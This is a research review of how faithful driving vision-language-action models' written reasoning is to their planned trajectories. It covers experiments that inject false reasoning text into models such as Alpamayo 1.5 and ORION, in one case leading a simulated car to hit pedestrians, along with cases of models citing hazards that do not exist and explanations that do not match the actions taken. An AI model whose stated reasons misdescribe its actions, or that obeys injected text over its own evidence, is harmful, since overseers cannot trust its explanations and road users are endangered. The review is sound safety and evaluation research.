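*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026), from Uber's autonomous-vehicle lab, reported more favourable results for Alpamayo 1.5. In the CARLA simulator, on a straight city street with a green light and no other road users, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with sentences they had written, such as "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." As a control, they put the model's own trace through the same procedure, and the model's plan did not change.

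In the open-loop version, they measured how much the injected sentence changed the distance that the car planned to cover in the next two seconds:

| Injected sentence | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.051 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.066 m |

The figures for Alpamayo 1.5 come from seven seeds with 38 planning steps each, and those for Alpamayo 1 from ten seeds. Every change is in the direction the sentence describes. In five seeds on a suburban street, the two braking sentences shortened Alpamayo 1.5's plan by about 0.33 metres, and the accelerating sentence lengthened it by 0.23.

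Nguyen and colleagues call the effect on Alpamayo 1.5 strong because, on the city street, Cohen's *d* was about −1.0 for the braking sentences and +0.6 for the accelerating one. But *d* measures the average change relative to its variation, so a small but consistent change can have a large *d*. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds travels 4 metres less than one that keeps its speed. The injected braking sentences shortened the distance by about 0.4 metres.

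The effect grows when the model drives. In closed-loop tests with seven seeds, the team injected the same sentence at every step and compared the distance covered with that of an undisturbed run:

| Injected sentence | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s | 95% interval at 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.2 m | −0.6 to +1.1 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m | −21.9 to −7.9 m |
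| Stop for a stationary car | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m | −23.0 to −17.1 m |

Each new plan starts from a lower speed than the last, so small reductions add up. The model also receives the car's recent motion as input, and may brake further because the car is already slowing. Some of the 20 metres could therefore come from the old shortcut of continuing to brake, after the injected sentence has only started the braking.

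The suburban street test relied on the model's own mistakes, which makes it closer to ordinary driving than a test in which an experimenter invents a pedestrian. With its own reasoning traces, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to finish the route in all four trials, and the traces cited speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the team replaced those traces with the accelerating sentence, the car finished every time. This suggests that the false statements helped keep the car from finishing.

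### When the text and the cameras disagree

An empty road gives a model little visual reason to reject a false sentence, so Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in the simulated road and injected text saying the way was clear. Without the injected text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The injected text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane.

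Four trials per condition are too few to estimate crash rates, but it makes sense that the text has the most influence when the visual evidence is weak. An average over many scenes could then hide large effects in the few where it is unclear what is ahead.

These results come from simulation, whereas NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, and simulated images probably weaken their vision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper bounds, but expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads.

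### How ORION brakes for the wrong words

ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so it has no such disadvantage in the simulator. Injected text changed its plans, but the changes had little to do with what the text meant. Over nine seeds on the empty city street, texts about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light in the car's way made the planned three-second path about 0.2 metres longer. When the model drove with the pedestrian text, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

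The team then looked for a text that did make ORION brake and found one among ORION's own traces. That text described a clear road and recommended keeping speed. It shortened the planned path by 0.43 metres on average, and the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.42 metres. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's traces on that route, shortened the path by 0.82 metres. With 150 repetitions in each answer, the path shortened by 3.7 metres.

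The direction of ORION's response and the results with shuffled text show that it does not follow its reasoning closely, although the size of the response alone could have suggested that it does. They also support Manalu and colleagues' finding that ORION reacts about as much to rows of filler as to missing text, and hardly at all to a reversed decision.

Yet ORION's text matched its driving well. Nguyen and colleagues compared the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down with the speed the model then planned. The two agreed 74–100% of the time for ORION, depending on the scene and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because Alpamayo brakes early and its stated intention is still to slow down when the car is already crawling. ORION's text is consistent with its driving without being faithful. Its words and speed agree because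 both depend on the same scene, much as AutoVLA's words and direction may both follow its driving instruction.

### Training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues began by asking whether learning to reason improves planning at all. They built DriveMind, a training set of about 50,000 real driving moments from nuPlan, covering 61 kinds of situation. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each moment. They gave it accurate scene data and the path the human driver went on to take, and told it to write as though it were predicting that path.

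The team then trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with different information removed. The "textual priors" in their experiments are the car's current state, its past positions and its navigation goal, all written as text. Scores run from 0 to 100 over a three-second horizon:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
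| Images and priors, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, priors without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made no meaningful difference to the scores, but removing the textual priors lowered them a lot. Song and colleagues therefore propose that current training teaches a model to plan from these priors, and that the reasoning is a by-product that doesn't cause the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

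The blind planner can't tell whether a light is red, so its score of 92.5 means that continuing the car's recent motion is enough for most of the benchmark's tests. Ego-MLP had a similar result on nuScenes. Stated reasoning about the road has little chance to help a planner that can do well without seeing it. The experiment shows that reasoning added nothing under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the same would be true at a junction where the right action depends on the light.

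More direct evidence comes from tests on trained models. In one test, researchers added a false sideways component to the car's stated velocity, equal to a tenth of its speed. At 8 metres per second, this error would by itself move the endpoint of the planned path by 2.4 metres over three seconds. Across 300 scenes, the endpoint moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift from the left became a drift from the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct reasoning trace based on the images, but then planned a path in the opposite direction.

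With the mirrored history, the planner followed a shortcut instead of its trace, which is some of the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. The attention weights are less clear. While this model generated its path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the priors, 19% to the trace and under 2% to the images. Attention is poor evidence of influence, but 19% gives no reason to think the planner ignores the trace entirely.

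The study does directly edit a trained model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe it as not doing so. The team replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. But the scores are too coarse to show whether the path changed. In the open-loop test, for example, a three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the human driver's path, and the average error can reach 8 metres before the plan loses points for it. A trajectory could shift by a metre or two, several times the effects that Manalu and colleagues measured, and receive the same score.

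### Why the conclusions differ

Manalu's and Nguyen's results mostly agree on the models that both groups tested. Both found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5, that the effect is generally weaker in Alpamayo 1, and that ORION does not follow the meaning of its text. They disagree mainly about whether to call the effect in Alpamayo 1.5 strong or weak, which depends on what it is compared with. A change of 0.64 metres looks small compared with the effect of removing all camera images, while a change of 0.39 metres looks large compared with the normal variation in the model's response. Neither change might show up in a nuPlan score.

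Differences between the scenes push the results in the same direction. On Nguyen and colleagues' empty streets, only the absence of an obstacle contradicts the injected text, and the images are unfamiliar to the model. The images in Manalu and colleagues' recorded drives are similar to those Alpamayo was trained on, and they often show the object or lane marking that calls for the original manoeuvre. A model that weighs both images and text should therefore follow the text less in the recorded drives.

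Song and colleagues studied other models, which they had trained themselves, so their findings don't carry over directly to Alpamayo. Their main comparison, between a model trained with reasoning and one trained without it, tests whether reasoning is functional, in Foutter and colleagues' sense of improving the driving. Editing a finished model's trace instead tests whether the model uses that trace. The results can differ, because a model could rely on its trace and still drive no better than a model that never learned to write one.

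RL post-training may explain part of the difference between models. Song and colleagues rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format, and found that planning still depended on the priors. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward that also includes agreement between the reasoning and the action, which encourages the model to connect them. Nguyen and colleagues credit RL for Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response. They report effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1, but the distances in their tables imply ratios of about 1.6 for the accelerating sentence, 8 for the pedestrian and 6 for the car.

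However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. Manalu and colleagues write that the two Alpamayo models differ only in post-training, but Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger backbone and more training data. RL could also improve driving without acting through the reasoning text. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasoning traces before and after RL on 200 samples. The RL version often planned a path closer to the human one even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

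### What the size of the effect says about faithfulness

Suppose a driving VLA detects a red light, and its internal representation of the light leads to both its written explanation and the braking. Overwriting the explanation leaves that representation intact, so the car still stops. The original explanation was accurate even though it didn't cause the braking. If changing the explanation has little effect on the trajectory, that is evidence that the model doesn't need to rely on its explanation to choose an action, but it doesn't prove that the explanation misdescribes the decision.

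To show that, a tester has to change the supposed cause. If turning the light green in the image changes the text to "proceed" but the car still brakes, the light was not the reason for braking, or at least not a necessary one. Song and colleagues made this kind of change by mirroring histories, and Manalu and colleagues did so by erasing a truck. Their results are stronger evidence against the explanations than a low percentage in an editing test.

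Even a large effect wouldn't show that the model used the stated reason. The edits all change the decision, with or without the reason attached, so the trajectory could depend on the word "stop" and not on anything after "because". The closest test of the reason alone is Nguyen and colleagues' pair of braking sentences, which combine the same decision with different obstacles. They shortened Alpamayo 1.5's plan by similar amounts, 0.35 and 0.39 metres. Since both obstacles blocked the lane, one would expect similar results whether or not the model used the reason. A better test would keep "stop" but change the reason from the red light to a pedestrian beyond the line, then check whether the stopping point moves.

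Nguyen and colleagues point out that a close link between text and motion also has a drawback, because a false sentence can make the car brake or accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for animals that were not there, and injected text made it hit pedestrians it would otherwise have avoided. A planner trained by imitation alone has no text that could mislead it in this way. Its record of the car's own motion can still mislead it, as happened to the driving VLAs in Song and colleagues' experiments, and an engineer has no written reasoning to edit to test whether this is happening.

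## Whether the stated reasoning is true of the scene

A reasoning trace can influence the car and still be false, as Alpamayo 1.5's sentences about nonexistent speed bumps and animals were. A trace can also be true but irrelevant, such as a sentence about a van parked across the road when the car is stopping for a red light. Researchers have tested driving models for both faults, and for the more basic fault of writing about a scene without using the camera images.

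### Answering driving questions without looking

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, gave 12 vision-language models questions about street scenes. Their benchmark, DriveBench, adapts DriveLM's questions about nuScenes drives. Each model answered with the original images, with images degraded in one of 15 ways (by fog or a failed camera, for example), and with completely black images. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, where random guessing would score about 33%:

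| Model | Original images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| People | 93.3% | |

Four of the seven models were about as accurate overall with black images as with real ones, though their individual answers may have changed. Many questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can guess from those clues. The other three lost 20 to 37 points, so they did depend on the images. Two of them fell well below the guessing rate, perhaps because they sometimes declined to pick an option.

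The problem was harder to detect in written answers. GPT-3.5 graded them from 0 to 100 and gave GPT-4o's planning answers 75.8 with images and 73.2 without. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any street, so it can get a good grade even if the model hasn't seen the street. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, most models became less accurate, and some replied that they couldn't tell.

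Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which may overstate that model's performance. None of the 12 models is newer than 2024, and only two were trained for driving. The text that newer driving VLAs produce does seem to depend on the images, though it may still misdescribe them. In the object-removal test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models stopped citing objects that the researchers had erased.

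### Comparing traces with labelled objects

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, compared Alpamayo-R1's traces with automatic labels of the cars, people, trailers and trams around the vehicle. They ran the released model, which had no RL post-training, three times on each of 100 recorded clips. A program searched each trace for keywords and calculated

$$F=\frac{|M\cap P|}{|M\cup N|}$$

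Here $M$ is the set of things the trace mentions, $P$ is everything labelled as present, and $N$ is the part of $P$ close enough to count as relevant. The score falls if the trace mentions things that aren't there or omits relevant things that are. It averaged 35%. A separate score for whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre averaged 50%. The paper's main fidelity figure, 42.5%, is the mean of the two.

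That figure doesn't mean most of the traces were false. Only 25 of 282 outputs, or 9%, named something that wasn't there. Omissions were much more common, and 94 outputs failed to mention a labelled pedestrian. The paper calls these 94 scenes, but with 100 clips and three runs each, many must be repeats of the same scene.

The evaluation counted a pedestrian as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. Alpamayo's training labels include only factors that directly influenced the decision, so many of these omissions are correct under those rules. In the red-light example, "Stop at the line because the light is red" would score zero, because the labels used for scoring would include the pedestrian but not the light. The trace is true, and the omission doesn't show that the model failed to detect the pedestrian.

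In 88 of the 100 clips, changing only the random seed changed the explanation, but the comparison appears to count any difference in wording. Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's image and covered a tenth of it. In 14% of these tests, the trajectory changed and the text stayed the same, which they call a silent failure, since nobody reading the trace would notice. Some of these changes may be harmless, because the same sentence can correctly describe stopping one metre or two metres before the line. They also don't report a control with clean images and fresh random noise. Still, in *Lost in Fog*, trajectories moved by 4.1 metres on average even when the explanation didn't change.

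The paper also proposes a formal condition for perfect faithfulness:

$$I(R;T\mid X)\approx 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The condition holds if the reasoning $R$ reveals nothing more about the trajectory $T$ once the scene $X$ is known. But a model whose trajectory didn't depend on its text could also satisfy it, since the model would produce the two separately from the same images. Foutter and colleagues' definition of mechanistic faithfulness instead requires that the scene reveal nothing more about the trajectory once the reasoning is known.

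### Sorting causes from bystanders

Keyword matching can't establish whether a trace picks out the right cause. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, address this by classifying the visible things in a scene by their effect on the ego vehicle. A thing $X$ is an active cause if

$$S(G)\neq S(G^{-X})$$

where $S$ is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, $G$ is the scene as it happened, and $G^{-X}$ is the same scene with $X$ absent for the previous two seconds. In the red-light example, with a parked van added, the categories would be:

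| Status | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Removing it would change how the car is moving | The red light |
| Dormant | It has no effect now, but one realistic move within half a second could give it one | A pedestrian at the kerb, turned towards the road and starting to move |
| Distractor | Neither applies | The van parked across the road |

Under these rules, a pedestrian who is standing still and facing away is a distractor, even beside a crossing, because otherwise almost anyone in view could count as dormant.

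The removal test has trouble when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If the pedestrian steps out while the light is red, removing either one still leaves a reason to stop, so neither is active under the formula. The labelling instructions avoid this by keeping both as causes.

The benchmark's questions follow the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Chembu and colleagues add a level for identifying causes in the first place. Questions about the red-light scene might read:

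| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Which of these things is making you slow down? |
| Association | Are you slowing down because of the parked van? |
| Intervention | If the van disappeared, would you drive differently? |
| Counterfactual | You are stopping. If the light had been green, would you still be stopping? |

A counterfactual question has to start from what the car actually did. Chembu and colleagues class a question as an intervention if someone could answer it without knowing, for example, that the car was stopping.

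Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal labels from nuScenes images, maps and object positions. People reviewed all 3,189 drafts and corrected 46% of them, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. The final benchmark has 7,285 questions about 815 moments. An independent annotator checked 365 of the answers and disagreed with three (0.82%). The categories are less certain. When two people labelled 50 scenes separately, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 for active causes and 0.63 for dormant ones.

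### How 13 models did

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. The best score, 70.6%, belonged to Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Guessing would score 45.8%, and four driving models did worse than that. The table gives overall scores for some of the models, along with their scores on two types of yes-or-no question:

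| Model | All questions | Would removing this distractor change your driving? | Two separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 77.6% | 28.9% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 93.0% | 26.9% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 79.9% | 12.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 37.9% | 66.4% |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 24.0% | 72.5% |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 8.9% | 50.7% |

The last column covers questions about whether learning one cause of the car's behaviour makes another less necessary to explain it. For instance, if a stopped lorry explains the braking, the braking is weaker evidence of a red light.

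Models that do well in one of the last two columns tend to do badly in the other. Chembu and colleagues think weak models do well on the two-cause questions because they habitually answer "no", but the same models do badly on the question about removing a distractor, where "no" is always right. A habit of answering "yes" would fit both columns better, if "yes" is usually correct for the two-cause questions. Either way, habitually giving the same answer probably accounts for part of many scores.

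The same doubt applies to the paper's broader claim that driving training teaches models to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. Chembu and colleagues infer this because, on average, driving VLAs scored 6.8 points higher on active causes than on distractors, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower on active causes. A model that tends to answer "yes" could produce the same gap.

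Scores below chance are also partly due to formatting. The scoring program looked for "yes", "no" or a letter and marked anything else wrong. ORION got 0% on multiple-choice questions, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to answers the program couldn't read.

They also had two AI judges grade the written explanations from 0 to 2. Every model scored lowest on recognising what a conclusion depended on, where the average was 0.54. ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, but its explanations averaged 0.19, so a correct answer is little evidence of a good explanation.

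### What driving training costs

To estimate the effect of driving training, Chembu and colleagues compared four driving VLAs with general-purpose models from the same families as their language backbones:

| Driving VLA | Score | General-purpose model | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 2.3 points |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 8.7 points |
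| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 11.2 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 33.7 points |

The comparisons aren't all exact. RecogDrive, for example, started from InternVL3 rather than version 3.5.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the RL rewards explain the differences. One of OpenREAD's rewards is for answering questions about driving correctly, regardless of the path the model plans. Alpamayo's developers reward agreement between its reasoning and its trajectory, which could discourage the model from reasoning about anything but ordinary driving. If so, the reward that made Alpamayo's text match its motion may have made the model worse at recognising causes.

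This hypothesis rests on three models, and nobody has retrained one of them with a different reward. The main text also attributes the gap between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA entirely to RL rewards, but the appendix doesn't list UniDrive-VLA among the models trained with RL. A simpler explanation for Alpamayo's loss is that its developers trained it mainly to write one short sentence before producing a path, so it may have become worse at answering test questions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judges also rated its written reasoning well below Cosmos-Reason-2's (0.71 against 1.19).

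### Answering well and planning well

Across the 13 models, causal accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory error (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an ADE of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the causal questions. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The models also produce waypoints in different ways, which affects ADE regardless of how well they understand causes. The result is a good reason not to infer one skill from the other, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated within a single model.

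Chembu and colleagues also told the models in words that the scene had changed, for example that a green light had turned red, and had them plan again from the original images. They compared the new paths with 1,000 reference trajectories that an AI agent had drawn up, subject to collision and road checks. ORION kept essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD responded best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for Alpamayo 1.5. But the images still showed the original scene, and it is arguably right for a planner to rely on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them.

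A smaller experiment used a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. The team masked the images, the car's past motion or both, and replaced the reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop and a left turn. OpenREAD's path changed with the new text only when the images were masked, and most clearly when the past motion was masked too. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not visibly change with the text under any condition. The two general-purpose models' paths also did not change with the text when the models had images, and were unusable when they didn't.

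Tests of four models in one scene are too little evidence for Chembu and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning is ornamental. They also judged the effects by looking at plotted paths, where a shift like the 0.4 metres that Nguyen and colleagues measured in Alpamayo 1.5 would be hard to see. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that these models follow their reasoning as an instruction.

### Checking every step of the reasoning

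*Alpamayo-R1* reports that RL post-training improved Alpamayo's reasoning by 45%, as scored by an AI grader. Foutter and colleagues found a less clear improvement in a human comparison, where the planned paths often improved but the explanations didn't. For each of 200 driving moments, an annotator judged whether the explanations from before and after RL differed and whether each one fitted the scene. The team then checked which version had planned a path closer to the human driver's.

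The sideways position of the path improved most reliably when RL had also produced a better explanation. Some paths could improve without better explanations even if the reasoning is faithful, because "Stop at the line" doesn't specify exactly how to brake, and a model can get better at braking without changing the sentence. The comparison shows that a better path is poor evidence of a better explanation, but with one annotator and six groups of cases, it doesn't show how often one improves without the other.

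Foutter and colleagues then tried to train for faithfulness directly. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, followed by 24 waypoints covering six seconds. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, makes five pairwise checks:

| Pair | Example of a failure at the red light |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The description mentions a green light |
| Description and justification | The justification cites a cyclist missing from the description |
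| Justification and decision | The justification calls for a stop, but the decision is to keep speed |
| Decision and trajectory | The decision is to stop, but the path rolls over the line |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for slowing down, but the path speeds up |

In practice, the check on the justification differs from the theory. Labellers of the critic's training data are instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written description. This tests whether the justification is grounded in the image, but not whether it follows from the previous step.

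### Why consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful

The checks come from an idealised model in which each step depends only on the one before it. With $o$ for the camera images and the car's state, $z_1,z_2,z_3$ for the three pieces of text and $a$ for the trajectory, this gives

$$p(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if the items in a pair agree and 0 if they don't. A whole output $\tau$ passes only if every pair in the set of checks $C$ agrees:

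$$\mathcal F(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in C}R(u,v)$$

Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every check if the checks were perfect. Each step in such a model gets all its information from the step before, so neighbouring steps should agree. Steps that aren't neighbours, such as the justification and the trajectory, should also agree, because the information passes through the decision between them. One failed check would therefore mean that the model isn't fully faithful.

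In this framework, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model that brakes only because the car is already braking could still pass all five checks.

Even the first half of the argument holds only if the model carries out each step correctly. If a model hallucinates a red light and brakes because of what it wrote, the text did produce the action, but it fails the check against the image. Pinocchio therefore measures a mixture of accuracy, logic and agreement with the path, all of which are useful but none of which is the same as faithfulness.

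### Training with the critic

The critic learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the examples contained deliberate errors, such as a justification swapped in from another scene. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with 87% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent pairs.

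During RL, the planner's reward combines closeness to the human path with the critic's estimated probability $c$ that each pair is consistent:

$$\text{reward}=-\mathrm{ADE}+\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\log c(u,v)$$

A further term rewards the correct output format. Suppose the text calls for a stop at the red light and the critic gives 0.9 to each pair that agrees and 0.1 to each that doesn't. Plan B stops as stated, so its reward is −2.50 − 0.53 = −3.03. Plan A has the lower ADE but crosses the line and fails both checks against the trajectory, so its reward is −1.75 − 4.92 = −6.67. Plan B therefore gets the higher reward, although ADE alone would favor Plan A.

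Foutter and colleagues trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 German ones. All the models in the table started from the same fine-tuned planner, and Gemini judged the text:

| Training | ADE | Passes every check | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| + RL for ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
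| + RL for ADE-independent match with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| + RL with Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's 4% and 18% gains are percentage-point differences between 61.4% and the two rows above it. Most of the advantage over the planner rewarded for matching expert reasoning comes from closer agreement between text and path. That planner described the scene more accurately. Even with Pinocchio, nearly a third of the descriptions failed the check against the image. Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final verdicts, so the gains may partly reflect Gemini's biases.

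To test rare situations, the team used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about five scenes to three, which could easily be chance.

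The Pinocchio planner produced an appropriate path in about 21 scenes and appropriate reasoning in about 12, but the two were properly connected in only five. So in at least 16 of the 21 scenes where the path was appropriate, the text didn't correctly explain it. The tests were also open-loop and used artificial images, so they don't show whether the planner would have avoided the hazards.

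## Adding retrieved drives and a logic check to a multimodal model

The Pinocchio critic is itself a neural network, so relying on its output means trusting another model. Other researchers give the planner material that people can inspect, such as a stored drive through a similar scene, a passage of traffic law or an explicit rule. An imitation-trained planner also learns from past drives, but their influence is spread over millions of parameters, so nobody can list the drives behind a particular decision. Retrieval augmentation, which involves looking up relevant cases or texts and adding them to the model's input, lets an engineer see what the model received, but not whether the model used it.

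### Finding a similar drive

*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the annotated dashcam videos of BDD-X. The model has seven billion parameters and takes in eight video frames along with the car's recent speed, acceleration, curvature and heading. It describes what the car is doing, gives a reason, and predicts the speed and change of heading for the next frame.

To search for similar drives, a small network turns the video and 28 motion values into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that serves as the scene's address. Scenes with similar embeddings count as similar. The network learns these addresses from groups of three recorded scenes, with the loss

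$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(\lVert a-p\rVert_2-\lVert a-n\rVert_2+m,\;0\big)$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of one scene, $p$ that of a scene with a similarly worded human explanation, and $n$ that of a scene with a differently worded one. The margin $m$ is 0.5. If $a$ is 0.4 from $p$ and 0.7 from $n$, the loss is 0.2, so training keeps moving $p$ closer to $a$ and $n$ farther away. Two drives therefore count as similar if annotators explained them in similar words.

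The system puts the two closest drives into the prompt before the current scene, each with its video, motion record, description and reason. In the paper's sample prompt, the reason given for one retrieved drive is "Because traffic has stopped in front." The expected answer for the current scene is the same sentence.

An engineer can open the retrieved drive and check whether it resembles the current one. But a correct answer to the sample prompt proves little, since a model could produce it by copying the old reason without looking at the new video. When the scenes differ, a copied reason would describe the old drive instead of the current one. RAG-Driver once explained slowing down by a stop sign that did not exist. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned a spurious correlation from limited data. An engineer could check the two retrieved drives to see whether the stop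 sign came from one of them.

The table shows how retrieval changed the model's output on BDD-X. The first two scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a text matches human wording:

| Retrieved drives | Description | Reason | Speed error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222.1 | 58.9 | 0.67 m/s | 5.61° |
| Two, matched by video | 222.1 | 83.1 | 0.78 m/s | 5.61° |
| Two, matched by video and motion | 260.9 | 109.1 | 0.69 m/s | 4.48° |

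With the better search, the score for reasons nearly doubled, while the speed prediction got slightly worse. The heading error fell by a fifth, so the retrieved drives probably have some effect on the predicted motion. Much of the gain in the text could come from repeating the annotators' stock phrases, which raises the CIDEr score whether or not the reason is true.

Searching by motion also reintroduces an old problem, because a car that is already braking will tend to retrieve drives in which other cars were braking, together with the reasons annotators gave for it. In the red-light example, the explanation "because the light is red" could come from a drive that the system selected mainly because both cars were slowing down.

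Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on 58 questions about drives in London, letting it retrieve only American drives. The score for reasons rose from 4.7 to 17.1 but remained far below the American result. They did not test the model in closed-loop driving.

### Looking up the law

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that retrieves passages of traffic law and cites them for each decision. These passages are easier to verify than stored drives because a reader can compare them with the published text.

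GPT-4o describes the camera images and writes a search query. The system compares the query with paragraphs from Massachusetts law, Boston's traffic rules, the state driving manual, 12 court cases and 10 unwritten driving customs, then selects five sentences from the best matches. GPT-4o sorts these sentences into binding rules and safety advice, and checks each available action against both. An action is compliant if it breaks no binding rule, and safe if it also follows the advice. The system chooses an action that is both compliant and safe.

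Cai and colleagues ran 30 written scenarios with and without the retrieved law. This is a real intervention on the retrieved text. The share of correct decisions rose from 76% to 100%, and some individual verdicts flipped:

| Scenario and action | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left on red from one one-way street into another | Illegal | Legal | State law |
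| Pass a stopped school bus on a divided road | Illegal | Legal | State manual |
| Overtake at a junction | Legal | Illegal | City rule |
| Drive on the shoulder with no emergency | Legal | Illegal | Court case |

Each verdict changed in the direction the passage calls for, so the retrieved text determined the decision in these cases. ORION's written reasoning failed a similar test, because reversing its stated decision hardly changed its path.

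The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers found the scenarios by reading the same city rules and driving manual that the system searches, so for many of them the right passage was certain to be in the collection. The scenarios were also written descriptions, so the system did not have to recognise anything in an image.

One of the verdicts counted as correct is doubtful. At a T-junction, the system ruled that continuing at constant speed was illegal, citing a passage in the manual that advises drivers who "may have the legal right-of-way" to make sure the other driver is yielding. But that passage reads as advice to a driver who has priority. A reader can spot the problem only because the system shows its source, which is a good argument for this kind of design.

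On real images from nuScenes, the system was right in 32 of 35 hand-picked cases. The team also replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and the system correctly ruled that a right turn on red was illegal there. This test used a single scene, and GPT-4o may already have learned the rule in training. Running the same images with the Boston documents would have shown whether the ruling depended on the retrieved law.

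The decision still depends on GPT-4o's description of the scene. If the description omits a "No Turn on Red" sign, the search may return the general rule that allows turning on red. The system would then cite a real rule for an illegal decision.

Retrieval and reasoning take two seconds on average when the system explains its verdicts, and 0.67 seconds when it gives only verdicts and rule numbers. In two seconds, the car in the red-light example covers 16 of the 18 metres to the stop line. Cai and colleagues consider these times fast enough for high-level decisions, which they say need updating about once a second, but only the version without explanations meets that rate. In their road test on the UCLA campus, a human drove while the system ran in the background.

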